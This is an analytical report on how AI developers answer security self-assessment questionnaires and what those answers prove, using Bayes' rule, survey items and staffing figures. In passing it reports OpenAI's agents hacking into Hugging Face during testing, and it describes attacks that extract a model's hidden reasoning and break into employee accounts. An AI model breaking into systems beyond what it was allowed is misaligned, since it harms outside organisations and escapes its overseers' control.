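# Security Self-Assessment Questionnaires for AI Developers and What Their Answers Prove

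## Who asks AI developers about their security, and what an answer can tell them

A security self-assessment questionnaire is a fixed set of questions that an organisation answers about its own practices, and no outside party checks the answers first. The companies that build the most capable AI models now receive such questionnaires from several sources. The questions cover how many people work on security, which certificates the company holds, who tries to break into its systems, and how it protects its models from theft. The respondent is the person or team that fills in the form for the company.

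Companies and the people who question them usually keep completed questionnaires private. One exception is the cybersecurity page of the survey behind the *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), where anyone can read both the questions and the answers. The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Readers need to know what the companies are guarding before they can judge what such answers are worth.

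### What a developer guards, and from whom

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, called the weights a developer's "crown jewels" because they condense its whole investment in data, algorithms and computing power. Meta, however, was publishing the weights of its best models in 2024, and the institute's reviewers criticised it for that.

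Unreleased methods are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A year of that progress is equivalent to having roughly three times the computing power. Methods are harder to protect than weights, which sit on servers that a company can lock down, because know-how is spread across code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, and an employee can give it away in a casual conversation.

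Information can also leak from a meeting. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. People who met there often discussed proprietary research, product plans and dealings with government, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, but the charge has not been proven. OpenAI said publicly that it had no indications of his taking "model weights, source code, or customer data", according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. That is a reasonable list of what a developer guards, but it omits conversations, which are what a microphone picks up.

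Customer data means account records and whatever people have typed or uploaded. The systems that train models and serve them to users also need protection, partly because attackers can use them to reach everything else. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. They reached internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a syndicated Reuters report. OpenAI said the repository does not contain its model weights.

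A competitor may not need to break in to copy a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* addresses collecting a model's outputs without permission and training a second model on them. The second model can gain advanced abilities without the original's safeguards.

Attackers range from opportunistic criminals to state agencies, and RAND researchers counted 38 distinct routes to a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the research by Irregular, the security firm of one of its co-authors. Developers also face insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or damages what they can reach. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee on charges of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, NDTV reported.

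A developer's security also depends on its suppliers. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model, which is unusually good at exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations. In April 2026 news broke that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors had gained access and shared it with colleagues. The group had guessed the model's online location from the way Anthropic named earlier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. Developers therefore also have to consider what their models might do to computer systems, a risk that no question on the institute's 2024 cybersecurity page covers.

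### Four kinds of asker

Campaign groups question developers in order to rank them. The Future of Life Institute compares companies in public to push them towards safer conduct. In 2024 it gave the survey responses and other evidence to a panel of experts, who assigned letter grades, and it lowered the grade of any company that would not engage by one step. Companies answer knowing that journalists and competitors will read every line. The institute still publishes its index but has dropped security from its survey. For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, five of nine companies returned a survey about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety practices.

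International bodies ask to promote transparency. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects reports from AI developers under a framework that originated in the G7. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists transparency, accountability and comparable information as aims. The reports are not graded, and the OECD stresses that participation is not an endorsement or a certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. By May 2026, more than 50 companies had pledged to report, according to the OECD (2026).

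Customers have a narrower interest: a hospital considering running patient records through a model wants to know whether its own data will be safe in the product, and may care very little about whether a foreign state could steal the weights. Customers can refuse to sign a contract, which gives them more leverage than any ranking has. The largest potential customer is a government. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) sketch a scheme in which US agencies would buy only from developers that pass a security authorisation, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data.

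Finally, regulators want to know whether a company meets a rule, and they can punish it if it does not. In the strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues propose, a developer first registers its model and submits a self-assessment. Officials then assign it a risk tier, review its security plan and inspect its premises, and the government runs its own break-in attempts. Mitch and colleagues also consider letting developers regulate themselves, but they rate that option lowest for the security it would achieve.

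A company may answer the same question differently depending on who asks. If the answers feed a public ranking, the company has reason to make itself look good, but also to withhold details that would help an attacker. If a customer asks, a sale is at stake. A regulator may fine the company for falsely answering yes, which makes a yes to a regulator somewhat more believable.

### The terms on the forms

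A control is a specific security measure, such as requiring a second login factor. Forms usually list security staffing in full-time equivalents (FTE). One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people who each spend half their working week on security make one FTE.

Several items concern attacks that the company has authorised. A penetration test is a commissioned, time-limited attempt to break into an organisation's systems. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report security flaws. The term "red teaming" is easy to misread because AI developers use it for two unrelated activities. Infrastructure red teaming means imitating an attacker against the company's networks, offices and staff. Model red teaming means trying to make an AI model produce harmful or forbidden behaviour. The institute's 2024 survey uses the term in both senses, for infrastructure in question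 4 and for models in question 41.

OpenAI provided an example of each in November 2026. On the 2nd, it announced an infrastructure red teaming exercise in which researchers from Cathedral, a firm that had claimed a break-in at Anthropic only days earlier, would help OpenAI's own teams attack its defences. The company also carried out model red teaming on its new GPT-6.2 Astra, using automated attacks to try to extract the reasoning that the model keeps hidden from users. The attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 54% for an earlier model with its original safeguards. A company could do very well at model red teaming and still have poor infrastructure security.

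Three more terms describe who vouches for a statement. A certification is an outside body's statement that an organisation meets a written standard, such as ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security. An attestation report, such as a SOC 2 report, gives an auditor's opinion on controls that the company itself describes. A self-report is only the company's own word. "We hold ISO 27001" on a questionnaire is still self-report until somebody looks at the certificate. The certificate's scope, meaning the products, systems, sites and period it covers, also matters, because a certificate for the billing system is no evidence about the machines that train the models.

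(Policy writers muddy this by using "self-attestation" for a company's unchecked word. The introduction to the 2026 index has it in that sense, where the Future of Life Institute notes calls for "external verification rather than self-attestation". No auditor is involved.)

### How far an answer should move the reader

Suppose a company answers yes to a question about some control. How much more confident should the reader now be that the company is well secured? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

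$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{well secured})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{poorly secured})}$$

The odds are the probability that the company is well secured divided by the probability that it is not. The prior odds are the odds before reading the answer, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the answer is from a well-secured company as from a poorly secured one. If the ratio is 1, the reader has learned nothing about whether the company is well secured.

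The percentages in this example are invented, since nobody knows the real ones for AI developers. Suppose that 100 of 200 companies are well secured and 100 are poorly secured, so the prior odds are even. If 95% of the well-secured companies and 70% of the poorly secured ones answer yes, there are 165 yeses, of which 95, or about 58%, come from well-secured companies. The likelihood ratio for a yes is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, and a yes raises the probability that a company is well secured only from 50% to 58%. A no is more informative. Of the 35 companies that answer no, only 5 are well secured. The likelihood ratio for a no is 0.05/0.30, or one sixth, and a no lowers the probability from 50% to about 14%.

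A reader usually learns more when a company admits that it lacks a security control than when it claims to have one. A poorly secured company has many reasons to claim controls it lacks, and some of them are innocent. For example, the respondent may believe that a written policy is being followed when it isn't. There are few reasons for a well-secured company to report that a control is missing.

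Strict wording is the main reason a well-secured company might still answer no. If a question asks whether a control covers *all* products, an honest company with one small exception has to say no. Suppose that 20% of well-secured companies answer no instead of 5%, with everything else unchanged. A no then lowers the probability of good security only to 40%. Careful respondents look worse than careless ones on such questions, and the reader has to allow for that.

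Adding up weak answers is also risky, because the same respondent gives them all with the same motive. Five yeses like the one in the example would raise the reader's estimate from 50% to about 82% if each were independent evidence, but in the extreme case the last four add nothing to the first.

The same formula applies when a company leaves a question or a whole questionnaire unanswered. Silence suggests poor security only to the extent that poorly secured companies stay silent more often than well-secured ones. OpenAI declined to take part in the 2024 survey, but this is probably only weak evidence of poor security, because a good security team may also dislike publishing its arrangements.

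### What "yes" might establish

This report has so far used "well secured" without defining it. An answer might establish any of four very different things: that the company says it has a control, that the control exists, that the control works, or that it would stop a given attacker.

The institute's 2024 form has an item on security cameras. A yes on a published form proves that the company said yes, and anyone can hold the company to it later, but it doesn't prove that the cameras exist. OpenAI did have cameras when someone planted the recorder there, and the criminal complaint draws on footage from inside the office. The cameras worked, recording Alfozan near the conference room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. But they did not stop someone from planting the recorder, which by the company's estimate had been in place for about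 two days when staff found it.

A reader therefore has to decide which of the four things is in question before putting numbers into the formula. A yes is fairly strong evidence that a company has cameras, because few companies would invent something that any visitor could look for. But the same yes has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that the company could stop an engineer who already works in the building, because badly defended offices have cameras too.

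## How the questions are written

One row of a grid in question 7 of the institute's 2024 survey covers security cameras at office entrances. Respondents could tick that cameras monitored the entrances at none, some or all of their workplaces. Even an honest answer of "some" could mean that a company has cameras at one office out of thirty or at all but one.

Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the UK government asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies in nine areas, including security controls such as the protection of model weights. It left the wording almost entirely to the companies, and each answered in its own prose. If a document did not mention background checks, readers could not tell whether the company ran none or had chosen to write about something else. Fixed questions should solve that problem, but they create others.

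### Twelve questions about cybersecurity

The Future of Life Institute sent companies 85 questions in 2024, on seven pages. Questions 1 to 12 make up the first page.

| No. | Subject | Answer format | Period | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Security experts working on frontier AI | Count, in FTE | February 2024 | The firm, without outside contractors |
| 2 | Five certifications and reports, among them ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | Yes/no grid | None given | "All products" that use frontier AI |
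| 3 | Penetration tests by outsiders | Two budgets (one for physical tests) and frequency | 2023 for budgets | Infrastructure for developing and deploying models |
| 4 | Infrastructure red teaming by the company's own staff | Number of people, total workweeks | 2023 | The firm's infrastructure |
| 5 | Bug bounty | Web address, median and average time to reward | 2023 for times | The firm's infrastructure |
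| 6 | Background checks by private investigators; security clearances | Grid to tick | At hiring or appointment | Four groups, from the board to "all staff" |
| 7 | Guards, access logs, cameras, key cards | Nowhere / some / all | None given | Staff workplaces |
| 8 | Approval by more than one person for system changes | Yes/no | None given | "All changes" to systems that deploy large models |
| 9 | Password managers, security keys, update monitoring, multifactor login, training | Yes/no grid | Time of answering | "All staff", and mandatory |
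| 10 | Chief information security officer | Name, in free text | None given | Leadership team |
| 11 | Five security frameworks or levels within them | Yes/no grid | Time of answering | The organisation |
| 12 | Clarifications | Free text | None | Any question above |

A company that answered everything would disclose a headcount, two budgets, an executive's name and a web address. Outsiders could check some of that, which is more than most questionnaires allow. Asking for both the median and the average time to reward a bug report is also useful, because a few reports that wait months will pull the average well above the median.

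The page is weaker on what a thief would want most. Model weights appear only in question 6, where staff with access to them are one of the groups a company might vet. The institute did not ask where a company stores its weights or how many people can copy them. Question 7 is about offices, although developers generally keep weights in data centres, and question 8 leaves out the systems that train models. (Two questions on the survey's transparency page also bear on security. They ask whether the company reports breaches to governments, and whether it shares information about threats with governments and competitors.)

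The answers also had little influence on the grades. None of the index's 42 indicators is about a company's own cybersecurity. The Future of Life Institute left out precautions if the evidence was not enough to tell companies apart, and cybersecurity was presumably among them. In the 2026 index, the institute said it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting model weights because they rarely disclose it.

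Although the 2026 form's 35 questions cover other subjects, they are better designed in some ways. Many offer graded answers. For example, a company reports the highest level of access it gave outside testers on a five-point scale, from the ordinary public interface to the model weights. Several lists end with "None of the above". If the institute had written its 2024 security questions this way, the answers would have been easier to interpret.

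### Open questions become tick boxes

The G7 framework has gone through a larger redesign. The first version opened to companies in February 2025, and nearly all its questions were open-ended. It followed a pilot in the summer of 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* puts most of the security questions into one item, with eight questions in a row and a single answer box. They run from general security practice, through the storage of weights, to "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?"

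A company could fill the answer box with a long description of its encryption without addressing insider threats. The OECD checks that organisations answer every question but does not assess the substance, so it would probably count this response as an answer.

The first version ends with a declaration that the company ticks to confirm that, to the best of its knowledge, its information is "accurate and truthful at the time of submission". This makes a deliberate lie slightly riskier but doesn't help when the respondent's colleagues have misinformed them. The printed form has no line for the name or position of the person who ticks the declaration.

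Version 2, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, followed on 28 May 2026. It replaces most of the open security questions with lists to tick. The OECD (2026) wanted a simpler form that would suit small and medium-sized firms. The wide intended audience is reflected in the first list of pledges, which includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as well as a preparatory school and RATP, the Paris transport operator.

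| Subject | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Is there a detection programme? | Question 11D: four measures to tick |
| Model weights and other valuable assets | How does the company protect and store them? | Question 11C: five measures |
| Security reviews | How often? | Question 11A: a box for reviewing measures "regularly" |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Are there incentive programmes? | Question 4: seven kinds, then details or a web address |
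| Secure testing | When does it happen, "if at all", and how? | Question 8: fifteen measures |

The lists make companies easier to compare, which is one of the framework's aims. Anyone can now count how many developers report that they log access to sensitive AI resources. Under version 1, that would have meant reading every essay and guessing whether companies that didn't mention logging did it. Question 12, on handling vulnerabilities, lists 11 steps from receiving a report to testing the fix. Question 11E still lets companies describe their main security measures in their own words.

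Questions 11A to 11D list a total of 23 measures on governance, technical controls, valuable assets and insiders. All four questions require an answer, but none has a box for "none of these". A company that does nothing about insiders has to tick something untrue, write under "Other", or tick that it has delegated these responsibilities by contract to a model or infrastructure provider.

The delegation box is sensible for a small firm that builds on someone else's model. But it could hide a good deal when a large developer ticks it, because it covers a whole list at once and the company doesn't have to name the provider or the duties it delegated. The OECD also lets companies skip the lists in question 11 and describe their approach under "Other", which produces the same kind of answer as version 1.

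Qualifiers weaken several of the checkboxes. One covers the use of hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that hold encryption keys) or trusted execution environments (sealed-off areas of a processor that protect data from the rest of the machine) "where feasible". The company itself judges what is feasible, so it can tick the box honestly with one such device in one building. The box for encrypting AI assets "as appropriate" also leaves the judgment to the company.

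Some boxes also overlap. Staff training on cybersecurity and AI-specific threats appears in 11A as governance and again in 11D as protection against insiders. A company can therefore tick two boxes for one annual course, including one in 11D even if it has no other protection against insiders, which is why ranking companies by their number of ticks would be a mistake.

The form also has no question about the number of security staff. It has an optional question about the organisation's total size, with four bands, the highest being "250 or more employees". Companies can also estimate the staff time they spend on compliance activities. A reader might therefore learn how much work a developer puts into compliance, but not how many people protect its models.

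Replacing free-text answers with checkboxes also changes how much each answer proves. Someone who describes a particular control unprompted probably knows that the company has it. On a checklist, the respondent can quickly tick a control they might not have thought of themselves. I expect poorly secured companies to claim more controls this way than in free text, so a ticked box is weaker evidence of a control than an unprompted description. An unticked box is better evidence that the control is missing than an omission in free text, since the respondent at least saw the option.

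The printed text of version 2 has no declaration of accuracy. The OECD's rules still require organisations to attest that their information is true to the best of their knowledge, and companies submit their answers online, so the declaration may have moved to the website.

### A supplier questionnaire with 320 questions

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that writes security guidance for cloud services, publishes a questionnaire for AI suppliers, the AI-CAIQ. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), the current version has 320 questions, based on a catalogue of 247 control objectives in 18 domains. Thirteen of the controls cover AI models themselves, including the protection of their weights. A supplier can fill in the form on its own initiative, or a customer can use it to evaluate a supplier (Virtualization Review, *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance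 Into Assessment Framework*, 2026).

The answers are yes or no. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), released on 23 June, also has a section where respondents justify their answers and provide evidence. That helps, because a single yes can cover many claims. In the alliance's older form for cloud services, the *Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire v4.0.2*, one question is whether audit policies, procedures and standards are "established, documented, approved, communicated, applied, evaluated, and maintained". Three kinds of document and seven verbs make 21 claims, which the respondent must cover with a single answer. A scrupulous company would have to answer no if just one of its procedures had never been evaluated.

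Suppliers can publish their completed forms in the alliance's public registry, called STAR. A Level 1 listing is based on the company's own answers, while Level 2 requires an outside assessment, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. A company can also earn a badge at Level 1 by having software validate its form, without an audit.

The leading developers have made limited use of the registry. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) includes the older cloud questionnaire, which OpenAI last renewed in June 2025. The registry has since marked it "Deprecated" because OpenAI did not update it in time. The alliance says this does not necessarily mean OpenAI fails to comply. In March 2026 the alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) showed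 a certificate for ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, but no completed questionnaire. A customer who wants either company's answers to the 320 questions will probably have to ask for them.

### What decides the worth of an answer

A question's terms are precise enough if two honest people at the same company would give the same answer. Question 4 of the 2024 survey fails this test because it begins with internal red teaming exercises and then asks how many employees conducted "internal pen tests". A company whose staff probe individual systems all year, but never imitate a full attack, could report a large team or none. Version 2 of the G7 framework has a similar problem with security policies "aligned with" standards such as ISO 27001, since a company can align a policy with a standard without meeting it.

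The period an answer covers matters because security changes quickly. Some questions in the 2024 survey cover a single month, some a calendar year, and others the time of answering. The institute gathered its evidence between May and November 2024, so two companies' answers about "now" could describe situations months apart. When the index came out that December, the figures for penetration testing budgets were already about a year old. The alliance marks old forms as out of date. It also gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as a sample question, and an auditor could disprove a "yes" to that, which would be impossible if the question said "regularly" instead.

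The respondent also has to know which part of the company the question covers. The institute told large corporations to answer only for the units that develop and deploy frontier general-purpose models. Without that instruction, a conglomerate could count security staff who protect its email service or its warehouses. But an AI unit may rely on guards, networks and security engineers that belong to the parent company, and the instructions do not explain how to count them. OpenAI's registry entry is narrower. It names four products, so its answers do not cover the machines on which OpenAI trains unreleased models.

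A question can misstate its scope even when its writer tries to be specific. The institute's 2026 form asked about each company's most capable public model and listed models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both companies had newer models by then, so OpenAI reasonably wrote about GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone who read only the list would have attached their answers to the wrong models.

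In the earlier example with 200 companies, "no" was the most informative answer, so a form needs a clear way to record it. Questions 3 to 5 of the 2024 survey have fields for budgets, team sizes and a web address, but no yes/no box. A company that left them empty might have had no programme, or might have preferred to keep the figures private. The "Not applicable" option in the OECD's questions 4, 8 and 12 is almost as ambiguous, because a developer without a bug bounty may tick it, and so may a firm that thinks the question is meant for somebody else. The OECD has a clearer option, "Not currently implemented", but uses it only for controls on AI agents.

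The software behind a form can select an answer that the respondent didn't choose. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI used a text box to describe how independent its outside testers were, and it pointed out that the form had automatically selected "Other". A reader who only tallied the boxes would have counted "Other" as OpenAI's answer.

Finally, a question can include a request for evidence that readers can check. A developer can easily name its security chief or link to its bug bounty page if these exist, but would find it awkward to invent them. The institute weakened this check a little by letting respondents submit a web address instead of an answer to its open questions, since a general page about security may not address the question. The OECD secretariat checks that links work, but a working link can still lead to an irrelevant page. In the alliance's older cloud questionnaire, the column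 where a supplier describes how it implements a control is labelled "Optional/Recommended", so a supplier can answer yes without explaining.

### One question rewritten

The 2025 question about an "insider threat detection program" shows how much the wording can change. A company that reminds its staff once a year to report odd behaviour could honestly say yes. Another company might log every access to its weights, regard this as ordinary network monitoring, and say no. A better version would be:

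For example, a company might be asked whether, on 30 June 2026, it automatically monitored staff access to the weights of its most capable model with unpublished weights, including access by contractors and in rented data centres. It can answer "no", "yes, on some of the systems that hold the weights", "yes, on all of those systems", "a supplier does this for us", "we do not know" or "we prefer not to answer". A company that relies on a supplier must name the supplier and the systems. If the company or a supplier monitors access, the company must also say when someone last tested the monitoring by imitating theft by an employee, give the title and date of the document that records the result, and state who may inspect it.

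The new question leaves out vetting, training and what happens after an alert, each of which would need its own question. But it makes the respondent commit to a date, a set of systems and a document. The date of the last test also gives the reader some evidence about whether the monitoring works, which the original question could not provide.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all companies monitor access to their weights properly. If 95% of those companies and 80% of the others answer yes to the original question, a yes raises the probability of proper monitoring from 50% to about 54%. Now suppose that 80% of the companies with proper monitoring tick "all of those systems" on the new form, but only 20% of the others do, because they would have to make a specific false statement and cite a document. That answer would raise the probability from 50% to 80%.

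The extra precision creates a security risk when the answers are public, because a company that ticks "some of the systems" tells a would-be thief that an unmonitored copy exists. A customer or regulator who promises confidentiality can ask the full question. A public survey would be safer if it dropped the choice between "some" and "all" and asked which outside body, if any, has read the test report.

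## Questions about security staff

The main reason to ask about staff is that a company can buy good security tools and still be badly defended if it employs nobody to read the alerts, install the updates and remove access that people no longer need. Salaries also cost more than written policies, so an accurate headcount gives a rough idea of how much a company is willing to spend on security.

In question 1 of its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked how many full-time-equivalent experts had worked on "frontier AI-related cybersecurity" in February 2024. Only two of the six companies filled in the form. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, answered 50, and x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, answered 0.

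### Fifty against zero

Of the 50 people in Zhipu's "Information Security Center", 48 worked on "content security", which means controlling what the model says. One person handled security operations, which Zhipu explained as monitoring the network and managing vulnerabilities, and another handled compliance with security regulations. Zhipu gave this breakdown in response to question 48, where the institute asked about safety teams. Its answers several pages earlier, read alone, suggested a substantial security team.

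Content security is real work, but it has little to do with preventing theft. Zhipu's answer to question 38, on risk tolerance, gives some idea of what the work involves. The company reported zero content security "leakage" of the worst kind and a rate of 0.02% for the rest. Leakage here presumably means forbidden output that reaches users, since a company would not plan for a fixed rate of data theft.

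The 50 experts in question 1 may be the 50 people in question 48, but the survey doesn't establish this. The main evidence is that the same company gave the same number in both answers. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which may explain the mix-up, since a respondent working from a translation could easily count everyone whose job title contains it.

Some evidence also points against the inference. Zhipu listed cybersecurity separately from content security in question 38, so someone at the company knew the difference. Zhipu also reported that five employees ran internal penetration tests in 2023, which is more than the two people outside content security, though the five spent a combined four workweeks on the tests, less than a tenth of one FTE over the year. And 50 is a round number that two separate estimates could both have produced.

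I think the inference is more likely right than wrong. If it is right, the comparison between Zhipu and x.AI changes from 50 against 0 to about 2 against 0, or 1 against 0 without the compliance post. Zhipu would still be ahead, but both companies would look thinly staffed.

The wording of question 1 could easily cause this problem. "Frontier AI-related cybersecurity" could mean protecting the models, protecting everything at a company that builds them, or even studying how criminals use AI to attack others. It is unclear whether an engineer who secures staff email counts, although a thief could well start with an employee's inbox. Part-time work is another problem. Ten engineers who each spend half a day a week on security add up to one FTE, but a respondent who counts only people with "security" in their job titles will write 0.

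### What the respondent can know

The institute asked in question 21 whether each company had an internal audit team to oversee its risk management. x.AI's respondent replied, "I, Dan, look around and go to various random meetings to see what's happening."

The reply is about auditing and doesn't prove that Dan supplied the zero in question 1, but it offers a rare look at how a respondent finds things out. The index's grading sheet attributes one of x.AI's survey answers to a "Safety advisor", so Dan was probably an adviser and not someone who ran security. x.AI acknowledges the limits of its other answers. In one, it names two outside firms that had assessed its model and adds that it will "maybe" work with a third.

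An adviser who goes to meetings would probably hear that the company was about to hire a safety team, and x.AI did answer question 48 with "Not yet but interviews starting". The adviser might also know whether the company had a head of security, but may never hear in a meeting about an engineer who spends a third of the week managing access permissions.

Policy employees, who often handle outside enquiries, have a similar problem. They know what the company has promised in public and which colleague to ask about the rest. The number they pass on depends on how that colleague read the question and whether they replied before the deadline. Even the head of security may know only their own team and leave out IT staff who do much the same work.

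x.AI's answer of zero security staff is embarrassing, which makes it more believable. x.AI also reported that it had no mandatory security training, which is consistent with having no security staff, although the same respondent may have given both answers. But x.AI reported guards and cameras at some of its workplaces, so someone was arranging some protection. The form had no "don't know" box for this question, so a respondent could have written 0 after checking that there were no security staff, or simply because they hadn't met any.

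Large organisations find it hard to count their security staff even when they try hard to do so. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 23 civilian agencies for the size and cost of their cyber workforce, a category that includes general IT staff. GAO sent the requests to the agencies' central personnel and technology offices, which should have this information. According to GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2025), 17 of the 23 agencies had no standard procedure for identifying cyber employees, and 19 had no documented process for checking the data. All but one had partial or no data on contractors.

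The agencies reported at least 63,934 employees costing $9.3 billion a year, or about $145,000 each, and 4,151 contractors costing $5.2 billion, or about $1.25 million each. Contracts cover more than wages, but the gap is so wide that the agencies almost certainly missed a large share of the contractors. GAO called the totals "incomplete and unreliable".

Job labels were no more reliable. In 2019 GAO checked 120 IT positions at six agencies against their written job descriptions and found that the agency's cybersecurity code didn't match the duties for 63 of them. Those agencies had official definitions to work from, while the AI developers had one sentence in a survey. A young company with a few hundred staff should find it much easier to count its security staff, but a unit inside Google or Meta that shares security engineers with its parent company might do no better than the agencies.

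Form designers could reduce the problem by adding one line for the respondent to state who supplied the figure and whether it came from staff records or memory.

### A named security chief

Question 10 was whether the leadership team included a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive in charge of protecting a company's systems and data, and what that person's name was. The only name in the published answers is Xiaochen Wang, apparently at Zhipu.

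The name of a developer's chief information security officer (CISO) is easy to check and gives outsiders someone to hold responsible after a breach, but it shows only that someone holds the title. A CISO who reports to the chief executive and can delay a product launch has much more authority than one who reports to the head of IT and has no budget.

Zhipu's breakdown of its Information Security Center adds up to exactly 50 people (1 + 1 + 48), with no separate place for a chief. Wang may have worked outside the centre or been one of the 50. If Wang was also the one person in security operations or the one in compliance, the chief had hardly anyone to lead on that side of the work.

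The institute could have attached conditions about authority to question 10, as it did to question 19, on chief risk officers. It specified in question 19 that the officer should be independent, have direct and regular access to the board, and have no responsibility for making money. Companies had to say if the role fell short of that description. Zhipu did mention, in its answer to question 50, a security and compliance committee made up of the company's management. That suggests that security issues reached senior people, but the answer doesn't show how often they met or what they decided.

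### Vaguer answers since 2024

The nearest equivalent in the institute's 2025 and 2026 surveys is a question about technical AI safety research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. It is clearer than question 1 in some respects, because it specifies that companies should count researchers and research engineers, and count each person only once, under their main team.

The clearer question has not produced better numbers. In 2025, Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that the matter was "company confidential". x.AI gave the most exact answer, reporting three people on one team and one on another. OpenAI said it had multiple teams but gave no headcount. In the institute's 2026 survey, Z.ai (Zhipu's new name) reported a "Safety Center" with "10+" technical staff. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects and named two leaders, but again gave no headcount. Anthropic and Meta also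 named teams without giving their sizes.

| Company | 2024: safety team | 2025: technical safety research | 2026: technical safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI / Z.ai | 50, of whom 48 in content security | "Company confidential" | "10+" |
| x.AI | None yet, interviews starting | 3 + 1 | Did not return the survey |
| OpenAI | Declined to take part | Teams, no numbers | Named teams, no numbers |

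Zhipu's figures of 50 in 2024 and "10+" in 2026 do not show that it cut its team. The 2024 figure covered a whole information security department, while the 2026 figure covers technical staff who do work such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). "10+" is also only a lower limit, so a company with 200 such people could truthfully write it.

Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer to have published a figure for security staff. In May 2025, it reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in "security and security-adjacent roles", to show that it had met its own standard for protecting more dangerous models. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force said the company expected that roughly 5–10% of employees would need to do such work.

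The figure of 5.2% only just reaches that range, and Anthropic did not define "security-adjacent". If a stricter definition excluded three of every 52 people counted, the share would fall to 4.9%, below the range. The report also doesn't give the total number of employees, so readers can't calculate how many people the percentage represents.

Anthropic replaced that version of the policy in February 2026. In the announcement, it promised regular public reports on risk and a roadmap of security goals, but gave no updated staffing share (Anthropic, 2026).

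Anthropic removed parts of its public roadmap, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections, but a total headcount would help them little. Zhipu's breakdown was more useful to attackers because it suggested that only one person was watching the network.

### Is there a normal number?

Anthropic's 5–10% is the closest thing to a benchmark for an AI developer, but it isn't very sound. Anthropic does not explain in the policy how it chose the range, and it also defined the category and did the counting itself. The range is part of a standard meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not against state programmes that single out the company. A developer worried about those programmes would presumably need more people.

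A percentage of employees is an awkward measure of security staffing in this industry. Five per cent of a 200-person company is 10 people, and five per cent of a 4,000-person company is 200. Yet the smaller company's model weights may be just as valuable and attract the same thieves. The larger company has more laptops and offices to look after, but probably not 20 times as much work protecting the weights.

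Software is also taking over some of the work. By May 2025 Anthropic was using its own model, Claude, to help review routine code changes. One of its 2026 goals is to run largely automated attacks on its own systems that find more flaws than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty combined. If that works, a count of human experts will leave out much of the company's security effort, and a falling headcount may no longer be a bad sign.

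Even very small staff counts are informative. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a screen around the clock takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, before holidays and illness. Zhipu's one person in security operations could not have done that alone, even without also having to manage vulnerabilities. An outside firm may have covered the nights, but question 1 excluded such firms from the count. A developer that pays an outside firm for good monitoring therefore gives the same answer as one with no monitoring, unless it explains the arrangement in the comments box.

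Above that minimum, the number is weak evidence of how good the work is. Fifty security employees might spend their days hunting for intruders or filling in customers' questionnaires. Outsiders would have good reason to ask what had happened if Anthropic's share fell from 5.2% to 1%, but a rise to 8% might mean only that the company had widened its definition of "security-adjacent".

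## Questions about certificates and standards

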